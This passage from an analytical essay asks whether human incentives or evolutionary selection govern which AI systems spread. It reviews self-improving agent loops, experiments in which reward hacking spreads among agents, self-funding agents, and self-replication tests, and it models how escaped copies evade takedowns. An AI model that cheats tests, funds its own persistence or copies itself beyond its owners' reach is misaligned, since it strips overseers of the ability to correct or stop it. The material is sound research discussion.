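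Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite this machine as a sign that AI research is moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that the machine is still a case of domestication, because humans chose both benchmarks and success on them largely determines which agents have offspring.

Boudry is right about the machine as Zhang and colleagues built it, partly because humans made the benchmarks and partly because the agents have no access to the formula or the archive. The machine used the formula to select which agents reproduced, without anyone inspecting each one, and in this respect it resembles Domingos's park of fighting robots. But those robots can capture their factory, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the formula and the archive outside the code that an agent may edit. If they had wanted agents that write short programs, they could have rewarded brevity, and a different set of agents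 would have spread. Human payoffs therefore still determine what the machine selects for.

Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to let agents modify the selection process too. Research has already moved some way in that direction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring whole clades, each made up of an ancestor and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, as making the self-modification procedure editable. An editable procedure doesn't by itself end human control of selection, because the agent may still face a test that it cannot edit. If the agent could also edit the test, it could gain offspring by making the test easier, and the researchers' wishes would no longer explain the result.

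Even if agents cannot alter a human-set benchmark, it may omit properties such as safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could then amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what people intend, over successive generations. They report no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which ran in isolated environments under time limits.

### How much AI research AI now does

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the program around a language model. At AI companies, AI now also does a large part of the work of training the models themselves. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that by the company's own figures, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About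 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company.

The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimated rate of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found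 most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

METR measured how fast models improve, not who chooses among them. AI could double that pace by writing code and running experiments while people still made every choice between candidate models. This seems close to how AI development works now. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this could change soon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but people at the company still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

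But people who judge results depend on whoever produced them. An AI system that runs a research task from start to finish makes many small choices, such as which experiments to repeat and which failures to mention. Humans may still make the final decision long after AI systems have taken over most of the comparisons behind it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. This is a long projection, since Claude's share was zero as recently as February 2026, but the direction is clear.

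### Cheating that nobody chose

Traits can also spread among AI agents while people control every copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the spread of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them built on one OpenAI model and the rest on five other commercial models.

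Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special-casing the test or tampering with it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. One way to cheat was to write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, where an automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, 33% cheated, even though the record was still empty. A further experiment traced most of the difference to one sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who didn't read it. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the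 agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A critic of evolutionary language could reasonably call this a badly designed incentive, since humans built a check that rewarded passing the tests and the agents passed them. That explains much of the first round but less of what followed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw these cheats in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that a visible cheat gives agents a method as well as permission, since every correct solution had failed.

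Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating seems to depend a good deal on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

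A behaviour can spread inside a human-run system even though the humans have forbidden it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in the teams that began with an empty record, cheating arose without being planted.

#### Spread without copying

No AI system in these experiments gained copies by cheating. The weights were fixed, and each position in the network had exactly one agent in every round. The Price equation separates this process from selection among systems. Every position leaves one successor, so $w_i = 1$ for all of them and the covariance is zero. The whole increase in the share of cheaters comes from the last term, which records how successors differ from their predecessors:

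$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{E}(\Delta z_i) = 0.30 - 0.11 = 0.19$$

One could instead count copies of a cheat, as Dawkins did with memes, since a cheat that other agents imitate leaves more copies. Selection among behaviours may then occur, although the copying is inexact, because every cheating agent in Vaid's first experiment wrote original code. But a behaviour that spreads this way can disappear when the shared record does. In another experiment, Vaid moved agents on to a second problem and wiped the record. The cheating rate there was 70% among those that had met an accepted cheat on the first problem, and 32% among those that had started with no earlier work to look at. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

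Cheating would begin to affect copying if the same tests determined which agents had successors. If a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine scored agents on Vaid's faulty problems, cheating agents would score higher than honest ones and have more offspring. If the offspring inherited the tendency to cheat, the covariance would become positive. Cheating could also spread through training if accepted work from one generation became training data for the next. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misalignment.

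### Why payoffs explain the delegation better than the choice

When a firm lets an AI system choose its own successors, economists would call this a principal-agent problem, which Cowen wanted a model of AI selection to include. Since "agent" already has another meaning here, it is easier to call the principal the owner and the agent the delegate. The delegate may have different aims from the owner or better information.

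An example with invented numbers shows how much the owner's payoffs explain. The owner's staff can evaluate 10 candidate successors, while the AI delegate can evaluate 1,000. Let $V$ be a candidate's value to the owner and $Z$ some other trait that the owner does not observe. The two are unrelated, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The staff choose by $V$. The delegate ranks candidates by

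$$S = 0.8V + 0.6Z$$

The best of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. The staff's choice is therefore worth 1.54 to the owner, and the delegate's is worth $0.8 \times 3.24 \approx 2.59$. The owner gains by delegating even though the delegate ranks candidates by a somewhat different standard. But the delegate's chosen successor also has an average $Z$ of $0.6 \times 3.24 \approx 1.94$, far above normal for a trait the owner never requested.

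The owner's payoff explains why the owner gave the delegate the job, but it does not explain trait $Z$, which could be a willingness to exploit faulty tests or a coding style that the delegate reads easily. The owner's reasoning would be the same in either case, but the resulting population of AI systems would differ. A flawed scoring rule is enough to cause this, even if the delegate has no aims of its own. If the delegate does have aims, an analysis of incentives has to include them too.

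The effect can also build up, because a successor that inherits the delegate's way of ranking will use it to choose the next successor. As long as new variants keep differing in $Z$, each round can push the trait further in the same direction. The manager who approves each release might see only the top three candidates from this ranking, in which case choosing a different one would barely change the result.

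### When owners can take the choice back

Defenders of the incentive restatement can reasonably reply that the owner can change the delegate's criteria or withdraw the delegation. An owner who keeps the arrangement because of its benefits is still, in a sense, selecting what it produces. In the example, suppose that each standard deviation of $Z$ reduces the owner's payoff by $c$. Delegating then yields $2.59 - 1.94c$, which falls below the staff's 1.54 once $c$ exceeds about 0.54. An owner who knows this will stop delegating, and human payoffs will again explain which successors spread.

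For this to work, the owner must learn about $Z$ from a source other than the delegate. This is fairly easy with the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the archive records every change to every agent, and the researchers can inspect the changes and return to an earlier version. It is harder for a company running tens of thousands of agents. Its tests may also be becoming less useful, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Even people with extensive access can disagree about what the measurements show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early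 warning threshold.

Vaid's results suggest that owners who notice a problem have some effective remedies. A note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. The choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a buyer could have avoided the behaviour by choosing that model. That supports the incentive restatement. However, Vaid notes a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so buyers would have to test for the behaviour in their own setting.

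The owner must also be able to bear the loss from the change. In the example, going back to human evaluation loses 1.05 standard deviations of value in every round, and a rival that keeps delegating avoids this loss. A law that applied to all firms could remove the rival's advantage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly states that the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

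Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after the work has passed hidden tests. When an owner lets an AI system choose successors, how well this protects the owner depends on who writes the tests. If people write them and keep them hidden from the AI, they can discover that the candidates it favours have a trait they dislike, and change the ranking. If the AI also writes the tests, the owner may never learn of a reason to reject its recommendation, even while keeping full legal power to do so.

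## AI systems that pay their own running costs

An owner who is uneasy about an AI system can stop paying for its servers. Almost any system today would soon stop running as a result, and the owner doesn't need to understand its code or tests. This would not work on a system that earned the money to pay for its own servers.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that AI systems that pay their own running costs could soon exist. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep operating, and plans and acts online without needing human involvement. Such an agent works without real-time oversight (operational independence) and earns and manages enough money to run without a fixed human sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or re-create itself on other machines, so that no single party can easily shut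 it down (persistence), and it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change (adaptive capability).

Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree, with four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks while a sponsor supplies the money, accounts and computers | The sponsor ends the process or cancels its access |
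| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | The company hosting it closes the server or account |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Also start copies of itself on other machines | People remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also test and install changes to its own strategies and code | No single organisation can |

An AI system can pay its own running costs without wanting to be independent. The agents that Qu and colleagues consider follow instructions and pursue a goal that a developer gave them, such as steady revenue, without rewriting it. The developer's aims explain why the agent exists. But if the developer loses interest or disappears, those aims no longer explain why the agent keeps running.

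### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost over some period, such as a week:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + H + F + W$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is average revenue. The costs are for running the language model ($M$), outside tools and services ($T$), servers and storage ($H$, for hosting), cryptocurrency transaction fees ($F$) and failed attempts ($W$, for waste). An agent can't open a bank account because it has no legal identity, but it can control the money in a cryptocurrency wallet by holding the key, and some sellers of servers and model access accept cryptocurrency.

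Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns an average of 36 dollars a day. It spends 30 dollars a day: 18 on the model, 3 on tools, 5 on a server, 1 on fees and 3 on failed attempts. If starting a copy costs 180 dollars, the surplus of 6 dollars a day pays for one in 30 days. If customers pay 20% less, the agent earns 28.80 dollars a day and loses 1.20. It can't fund any copies, and it will stop running when its savings run out.

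Breaking even on average doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose the 36 dollars a day comes from jobs worth 360 dollars, with a one in ten chance of a job each day, and the agent starts with 180 dollars. Its money lasts six days, and the chance of finding no work in that time is $0.9^6$, or about 53%, so the agent will probably go broke before its first sale even though it satisfies the break-even condition. A self-funding agent therefore needs reserves, or other agents to share the risk with.

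### Sponsors and customers

Once nobody sponsors the agent, the incentive restatement changes from "firms profit from the agent, so firms run it" to "customers pay for the agent's work, so it can afford to run". This is true of the example, where human demand governs the agent's spread and a one-fifth fall in what customers paid was enough to end the copying.

Customers can keep a self-funding AI agent running without any human deciding that it should run. A sponsor decides whether to run a particular system after considering its bills, its habits and perhaps the complaints about it, whereas a customer considers a product, such as a translation or a logo. Similarly, someone who buys soup helps keep a restaurant open without deciding whether it should open a second branch. The restaurant's owner makes that decision, but a self-funding agent might decide whether to copy itself with no person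 involved.

The difference matters because revenue isn't the only thing that affects copying. Suppose an agent earns $R$ a day, spends $C$, and puts a share $s$ of the surplus towards copies that cost $K$ each. The number of copies it can fund per day is

$$n = \frac{s(R - C)}{K}$$

Customers determine $R$ but not $s$, and they influence $C$ only if savings noticeably affect the work. Suppose one version of the agent skips checks that customers never notice, and so spends 27 dollars a day instead of 30. Its surplus is 9 dollars a day, so it can fund a copy every 20 days. The 10% saving makes copying 50% faster, even though the customers and the price they pay are unchanged.

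Demand also limits the total number of agents. As copies multiply, they compete for work and prices fall. When earnings drop to 30 dollars a day, the careful agents can no longer afford copies, but the agents that skip checks can keep expanding until earnings reach 27 dollars, by which point the careful agents are losing money. As in Alchian's account of firms, but without managers, how much customers will pay roughly determines how many agents the market supports, while the agents' costs and use of the surplus affect which agents those are.

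An agent that bought its own copies would be feral by Boudry's criterion, because no person would control its reproduction, even if every dollar it spent came from people. Companies that sell server space and model access could still refuse to serve it. At Level 2 this is the main human control left, but a host that rents to anyone who pays does not select the better agents, as a breeder would.

An agent can also get revenue from people who would rather not have paid. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent set to maximise revenue may drift from legal work towards spam or phishing if these pay better. Spam has willing buyers, whose incentives explain it in the usual way. Phishing victims lose money, gain nothing from the agent and would pay to get rid of it.

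### Customers who cannot tell, and customers that are AI systems

Many buyers of online work will neither know nor care which system did it. A government could, for instance, give them a reason to care whether an agent has an owner by making buyers liable for harm done by ownerless agents they hire. Human incentives would then affect which agents spread, but only if buyers could check whether an agent has an owner. Without reliable labels or registration, liability would reduce purchases from all agents alike.

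Qu and colleagues suggest tests that distinguish humans from machines in sensitive settings. Such a test would let a customer avoid AI altogether, but it would not help a customer who will buy from an AI system only if it has a responsible owner.

An AI customer that buys on a person's behalf spends that person's money. The person's payoffs explain the budget better than they explain the choice of seller, because the person has delegated that choice to the AI system. Similarly, an owner's payoffs explain the decision to delegate the choice of a successor better than they explain which successor is chosen.

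Self-funding agents might also buy from one another. Each such payment is revenue for one agent and a cost for another, so these payments cancel across the group. Costs paid to outsiders don't. For the group as a whole to break even,

$$\sum_i R_i^{\text{outside}} \geq \sum_i C_i^{\text{outside}}$$

If ten agents each pay 30 dollars a day to human-owned hosts, the group needs 300 dollars a day from outside, however much its members trade with each other. Human demand therefore still limits the group's size, at least until AI-owned companies supply the servers too. But how the 300 dollars spreads through the group depends on the buying agents' criteria. If they prefer sellers whose output they can process easily, those sellers will have more money for copies because of the agents' preferences, not human ones.

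### Self-replicating seedboxes

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built software that pays for its own copies. A seedbox is a server that stores files and uploads them to other people over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. Each seedbox, or node, in their system runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. It follows simple rules and has no need of a language model. Every twelve hours it goes through them in order:

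1. If less than two days of paid time remains, the node sends its Bitcoin to the richest live node it knows of and lets its lease expire.
2. If less than 30 days remains, it buys more time.
3. If it can pay for a child and still keep a large enough reserve, it rents a server, installs its own code there and passes on 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.
4. Otherwise it does nothing.

One inherited trait, caution, varies between nodes. After paying for a child, a node with caution $c$ must have enough money left to cover $60(1+c)$ days of running costs. The original node has a caution of 0.5, so it must keep 90 days' worth. Each child's caution differs slightly from its parent's but stays between 0.35 and 0.9, so the required reserve ranges from 81 to 114 days.

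The node code was real, apart from adjustments to its timing, but everything around it was simulated. The Bitcoin network was private, the server rental company was an imitation, and the servers were all containers (isolated environments) on one workstation. No user paid for anything, and a simulated day took about 22 seconds.

In one run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the original node €10,000 and no income. The fleet grew to 33 nodes within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. At €3.27 per node per day, €10,000 buys about 3,060 days of operation in total, however the nodes divide it, so copying only used up the money faster.

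In the other run, a program paid the fleet ten times its rent, though about half the money never arrived because the test network dropped payments. To avoid overloading the workstation, the program stopped paying when the fleet reached 60 nodes and resumed when it fell to 40. The fleet lasted 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths, until the workstation crashed. The run therefore shows that the copying mechanism works when money is plentiful, but it did not test whether anyone would provide that money.

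Dogariu and Pouwelse's study also gives a small demonstration of how copying can depend on a trait that no customer chose, in this case caution. There were no buyers, and the program divided income among nodes at random. Yet after day 200, low-caution nodes had about 50% more children per day than high-caution ones while income flowed. They also died slightly less often when it stopped, although Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected the cautious nodes to survive better. The paper concludes that selection favoured low caution. That seems too strong for a single run in which the most cautious third of the trait's range held 43% of live nodes on day 450 and the least cautious third 40%. The difference in birth rates is better evidence, and buyers' preferences cannot explain it.

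A live fleet would have trouble finding customers. Its storage costs about €241 per terabyte per month, roughly ten times the commercial price, so its most likely customers are people whose files other hosts refuse. The fleet is also still subject to human control. Every node checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs whatever is there without verifying who wrote it, so whoever controls the repository could shut down the whole fleet with one update.

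### Agents that have tried to pay their way

Experiments with self-funding software go back several years. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes an evolving program that its creators ran in 2022 on a test network, where the currency has no value. More recent projects have used real money, and for each it matters where that money came from.

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied Spore.fun, which a team at the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose value depends mainly on jokes and publicity, and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. An agent whose coin reached a total value of 500,000 dollars could reproduce, with random changes to its settings. The rules required an agent that missed this target to destroy itself. The original agent had thirteen descendants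 over four further generations. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about 114,000 dollars in its wallet.

That sum would cover a modest agent's costs for years, but it wasn't the kind of revenue the break-even condition requires. People who buy a meme coin hope to resell it at a higher price, and they don't have to value anything the agent does. Hu and Rong found that hype influenced survival more than any trait in the agents' design. This weakens the evolutionary account as well as the incentive one, because natural selection requires that an agent's traits affect how many copies it leaves. The developers also intervened repeatedly. They rewrote the launch procedure when automated traders bought up new agents' coins, and they kept a switch that could end any agent.

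Conway Research's *Automaton* attracted attention in February 2026. TBPN Digest (2026) summarises its founder Sigil Wen's idea as giving an AI system a wallet so that it can buy computing and pay for its own model use without a human approving each step. The project's documentation says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent short of money switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, while a successful one can fund a child agent. The documentation says that agents can survive only by doing honest work that others voluntarily pay for, but the software also includes a command that lets the creator add money, and Wen reports buying more servers for the agents to use. The documentation gives no earnings figures. Speculators had also begun trading a token associated with the project, as the promotional post *The $CONWAY Thesis* shows. There is therefore evidence of founder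 subsidy and token speculation, but not of agents covering their costs from sales.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative accounts because it reports the failures. The researchers gave six agents 600 dollars each and left them to find their own ways of earning money. They also removed a default instruction telling the agents not to pursue self-preservation. No agent earned enough to continue before its money ran out, and from 9 May the researchers paid each a daily allowance of 15 dollars. In June a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays by the agent sami, which the researchers count as the first income any of the agents earned on its own.

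Fuller accounts appear on sami's blog. *79 Days, \$2,370 Spent, \$50 Earned*, posted before the book sale, lists a single paid job and costs of 30 dollars a day. Revenue averaged 63 cents a day and would have had to rise about 47-fold to cover those costs. A later post, *170 essays 1 sale*, reports no further sales of the book. The allowance kept all six agents running, but Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeated a social media claim that sami had supported itself while the other five shut down.

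Masumori and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the agents' weakness at sustained, self-directed work and partly to a world that offers them almost no way to earn money. One publishing platform banned sami, another suspended it, a job market rejected all its bids, and many websites require a phone number or a test designed to exclude machines. People made these rules and could relax them if hosting AI sellers became profitable.

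The platform "build or die" listed 66 of its defunct agents in *The Graveyard*. Most had stopped when a user's deposit ran out. Trading would let an agent earn money without finding customers, but *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) found no sign that two large fleets of trading agents could predict which way prices would move. One fleet consisted of 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days. The other, which mostly traded simulated money at live prices, made a loss.

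### Completed work and profit

AI systems have become much better at work that people pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural designs and data analyses, along with the files a professional delivered for each. The median project cost 200 dollars and took 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI system's version as at least equal to the professional's.

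In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a new record of 15.8% in July 2026, set by the model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Qu and colleagues had cited the 2.5% figure in April 2026 as evidence that self-funding agents were still out of reach, but that figure is now out of date. The OpenLife agents also ran on older models, so their failure is weak evidence of what agents running on current models could earn.

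An agent can score high on the index and still lose money. If it attempts projects worth $V$, succeeds with probability $p$ and spends $c$ on each attempt, its expected profit per attempt is $pV - c$. At the median price and a success rate of 41.3%, expected revenue is about 83 dollars per attempt. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, gives spending limits of 150 dollars per project for Fable 5 and 50 for other models. At this success rate, an agent that spent 150 dollars on every attempt would lose about 67 dollars per attempt on average, while one that spent 50 would gain about 33. These figures are rough because the limits are ceilings from an earlier test and agents may succeed less often on expensive projects.

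The calculation also assumes that agents don't have to find their own work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need interaction with a client, and they gave every system a complete brief. A self-funding agent would have to find clients, agree terms and keep a good reputation even though more than half of its work fell short. The index also values each completed project at the price a human charged, which would fall if many agents offered the same work. Ordinary employment may require even more. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

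An AI agent's income also depends on who judges its work. In the July tests, AI evaluators overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D object, and an evaluator could detect the fakes only by opening the object's file. AI customers with equally poor judgment would pay for work that a careful human client would refuse, and this would keep some agents in business that could not survive on human demand alone.

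### Who keeps the surplus

If agents do become profitable, defenders of the incentive restatement can still reply that developers would want the profits and so would keep control of the agents' wallets. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. All copies could share a wallet with the developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the money. Each copy could have its own wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax. Or each copy could keep everything it earns. They expect developers to choose a shared wallet or a tax first, because both make money for the developer.

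They also argue that developers have a commercial reason to make agents more independent, since an agent that depends on no single platform will keep earning after one bans it. This gives developers a reason to make an agent independent of platforms, but not of themselves, because they gain nothing from an agent that keeps all its income. Their other explanation, that somebody might release an agent as an experiment, as happened with Bitcoin, better accounts for a fully independent one.

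One such release could matter because the tax slows copying. In the earlier example, an agent that pays half its surplus to a developer keeps 3 dollars a day and needs 60 days to fund a copy, while an otherwise identical agent that pays nothing needs 30. Developers' incentives explain why most self-funding agents would start out paying the tax, but not why those agents would remain the majority once untaxed agents compete for the same customers.

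## AI systems that copy themselves, and when copying becomes selection

An AI system that pays its own running costs still needs customers and someone to sell it a server, but one that installs copies of itself on other people's computers needs neither. Researchers have shown in tests that AI systems can make such copies, but the evolutionary argument requires more. A lineage, meaning the copies and successors that descend from a common source, dies out unless it makes new copies at least as fast as it loses old ones. It evolves by selection only if its members differ in ways that their copies inherit and that affect how many copies they leave, so an AI system could fill a million devices with identical copies without any selection taking place.

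### Making a copy

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran an early test with two openly available models of about 70 billion parameters (the numbers in a weights file). According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an online commentary on their paper, one model made a running copy of itself on a separate file system in 50% of trials, and the other did so in 90%. The models could therefore operate the necessary software, but the test didn't require them to get onto anyone else's computer.

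RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, divided replication into parts, such as getting money, getting computers and keeping a copy running. Models at the time could do many of these parts separately, but not all the parts needed to make a copy that lasts.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence on vulnerable machines. Two open-weight Qwen models succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts, and a successful copy could repeat the process on a new target. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was copying the weights of a Qwen model rather than its own, so its score measures how well one AI system can install another.

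The most capable models are hard to copy because they are so large. Security experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and that a model as large as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present. Small models have less data to move and can use whatever hardware they reach. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs its AI model on the computers it has taken over, so it doesn't depend on a server that its makers pay for.

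At the cheap end of this range, two Anthropic researchers report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about 55 dollars each according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The split model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so it would need about a month to write a million tokens.

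In a simulated network of eight devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

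Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper bound because of the open access. The instruction to spread seems less important for the incentive question, since a person could give it once and have no control over any later copy. A more important limitation is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it, so switching off that server would have stopped the whole population.

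### Keeping a population going

Qu and colleagues describe persistence as a race between copying and removal. If $b$ is the number of new copies that each running copy makes per week, and $d$ is the takedown rate, meaning the share of running copies that people shut down or that fail for other reasons, the population grows when

$$b > d$$

With the invented figures $b = 0.20$ and $d = 0.15$, the population grows by about 5% a week and doubles in $\ln 2/0.05 \approx 14$ weeks. If people raise the takedown rate $d$ to 0.25, the population shrinks by about 5% a week and halves every 14 weeks. It shrinks as long as people remove copies faster than new ones appear, even if they miss most of the copies in any given week.

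The condition describes an average, so a small population can satisfy it and still die out. If each copy succeeds or fails independently, a population that starts with $n$ copies eventually dies out with probability $(d/b)^n$. At the lower takedown rate, a population that starts with a single escaped copy has a $0.15/0.20 = 75\%$ chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance falls to about 6%. The copies from one accidental escape may therefore die out, but if there are many escapes, the copies from at least one will probably survive.

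None of the replication results above includes a measured takedown rate, because testing whether a model can copy itself doesn't require anyone to remove the copies. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to spread slowly, doubling over days. If the number of copies doubled every four days without takedowns, the population would shrink only if people removed copies in under six days on average ($4/\ln 2 \approx 5.8$). That might be easy on a company network with security staff. It would be harder on television boxes in private homes, because an owner who notices only that the box has slowed down has little reason to investigate.

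Human incentives still explain much of what happens here. For example, a law that made manufacturers liable for insecure devices would give them a reason to issue repairs, which could lower $b$ and raise $d$. Owners' and manufacturers' payoffs would then help determine whether the population survived, even though no person decided to make any of its copies.

### A variant that takedowns miss

Whether the population survives is a separate matter from which of its members spread. Suppose there are 10,000 copies when people raise the takedown rate to 0.25, and that 1% of them differ in some inherited way that leaves their takedown rate at 0.15. All the copies still reproduce at 0.20. The ordinary copies shrink by about 5% a week while the variant grows by about 5%, so the ratio of variant to ordinary copies follows

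$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{0.10t}$$

where $p$ is the variant's share after $t$ weeks. It reaches a half when $t = \ln 99/0.10$, or about 46 weeks.

| Week | Ordinary copies | Variant copies | Total | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 23 | 3,100 | 320 | 3,400 | 9% |
| 46 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 69 | 310 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 91% |
| 92 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 99% |

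The campaign looks like a success for most of a year because the total falls by 80%. The total is lowest when the variant reaches half of the population, and then it rises again. A defender who counted only the total would learn of the problem around then.

Nobody chose this variant, since the defenders wanted fewer copies of every kind. But the selection pressure came from people, because without the campaign both kinds would have had the same takedown rate and the variant would have stayed at 1%. The defenders' payoffs explain why they ran the campaign, and perhaps why they used a cheap method with gaps, but not which copies the method happened to miss.

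Spending more money on the same method makes the variant spread faster. If the takedown rate for ordinary copies rises to 0.45 while the variant's stays at 0.15, the variant reaches half of the population in about 15 weeks. If the defenders instead pay for a method that removes both kinds at a rate of 0.25, both shrink and the variant loses its advantage. Human payoffs, such as the government bounty on destroyed copies, can thus affect which variants spread without giving humans control of the copying.

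### The objection from exact copying

The example assumes that the copies differ, but copies of a file are normally identical. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the underlying argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering Perry Metzger, who had written that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue that there might be almost none of that pressure.

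Corporations compete, go bankrupt and sometimes start new corporations, but a spin-off may barely resemble its parent. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, selection can accumulate over at most four generations. Yudkowsky concludes that people design nearly everything complicated about a corporation, and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs work.

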